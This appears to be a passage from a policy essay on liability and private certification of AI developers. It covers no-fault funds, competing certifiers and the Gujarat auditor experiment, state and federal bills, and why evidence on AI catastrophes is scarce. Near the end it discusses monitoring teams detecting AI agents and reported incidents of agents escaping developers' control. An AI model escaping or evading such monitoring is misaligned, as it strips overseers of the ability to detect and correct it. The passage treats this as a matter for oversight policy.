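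Victims would also need another source of compensation. Haykel discusses no-fault schemes, which pay injured people regardless of who was to blame. The United States has one for vaccines, financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented. A similar fund could pay the hospital in the example with the criminal. A developer whose contribution didn't depend on its safety would have no financial reason to improve, so somebody would have to identify the riskier developers and the fund would have to charge them more.

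### Certifiers that compete for clients

Ball considers it essential to have several certifiers. They could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, and the public might learn which approach works best. But developers could also choose the most lenient certifier. Ball recognizes this danger and includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom".

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) found that auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half of the 473 plants in their field experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked again. These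 auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the studies of compliance programs because the researchers assigned plants to the new system at random. It supports Ball's view that private checking can work, but under conditions quite different from the ones he proposes. If the government assigned certifiers to developers, the certifiers could no longer compete for clients. A compromise might be to let each developer choose whose standards to follow, while the government assigns someone to check compliance. Illinois's rules on auditors' independence may not be enough, because an auditor that hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to please its client.

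The small number of developers would make certifiers more dependent on each of them. If six developers were split evenly among three certifiers and all paid the same fee, a certifier that refused to certify one of its two clients could lose half its income. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant as a client could look for work at hundreds of others.

A certifier could become too close to the industry even if money were no problem, because few experts are independent of the developers. The government could revoke a lax certifier's license, but only if it noticed the laxity. With no serious accidents to compare, a certifier that asked for meeting minutes and alert logs might look no better than one that only read the framework and approved it.

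Legislatures could reduce these risks by giving the certificate limited force. Certifiers have more reason to be thorough if a court may later examine their work, and developers have less reason to look for a lenient certifier if a court may reject the certificate. Italian judges can already examine and reject organizational models that follow an industry code. However, developers would value such a certificate less, and fewer might volunteer for certification.

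### What became of the bills

California considered a plan similar to Fathom's in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The attorney general would have designated the private organizations, and developers could have used their certification as a defense in injury suits. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that May and does not appear to have become law. The state instead enacted SB 53, which gives developers no immunity.

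Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in Congress in June 2025. It would have protected developers from some lawsuits over errors in AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers published enough technical information about their models. It did not require outside certification. The bill does not appear to have passed.

A February 2026 bill in the Illinois Senate would also have given developers immunity in exchange for publishing a safety protocol. It would not have required anyone outside the company to confirm that the developer followed the protocol, so D could have qualified even with its idle committee. SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July, instead requires independent audits and provides no such immunity.

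### How far the evidence applies to AI

Frakes and Jena could detect a change in the quality of care because American hospitals treat millions of people and record what happens to them. No one could do the same for AI catastrophes. If each of six developers had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be one about every 167 years on average (1 ÷ (6 × 0.001)). A certification scheme that halved the risk would lengthen the average wait to about 333 years, and nobody could tell from the record whether it had worked.

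Researchers studying AI developers would also lack a comparison group. Malpractice researchers could compare states because states changed their rules at different times. But the same few developers sell the same models in every state, and a developer that improved its monitoring because of a California rule would probably not keep a weaker system for its agents elsewhere. If every developer joined a certification scheme, researchers could only compare each developer with its own past, when its models were less capable.

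Medicine also had experts who could write guidelines with some confidence. By the time Maine's doctors wrote their rule on neck X-rays, researchers had studied enough patients to know who was likely to have a fracture. AI developers have no comparable evidence on how many analysts it takes to stop an agent. Any number a certifier chose might be out of date within months. Some of Maine's guidelines became obsolete even though medicine changes far more slowly. A certifier could revise its standards more often than a legislature could, but frequent revisions would give developers more opportunities to lobby for weaker standards.

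Some of the findings depend less on these differences. Companies in several industries kept their promises better when someone was responsible for keeping them and when outsiders were watching, and I see no obvious reason why AI developers would be different. The Gujarat researchers could check whether auditors were telling the truth by measuring emissions again, without waiting for a disaster. Likewise, an outside evaluator could release a harmless test agent inside D's systems and see whether the monitoring team noticed it.

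Researchers could also count smaller incidents, such as OpenAI's reported losses of control, which are much more common than catastrophes. If all developers had to report every escape in the same way, a certifier could at least see whether the numbers were falling. But a developer can report only the escapes it notices, so D, with so few analysts, might report fewer than any of its competitors.
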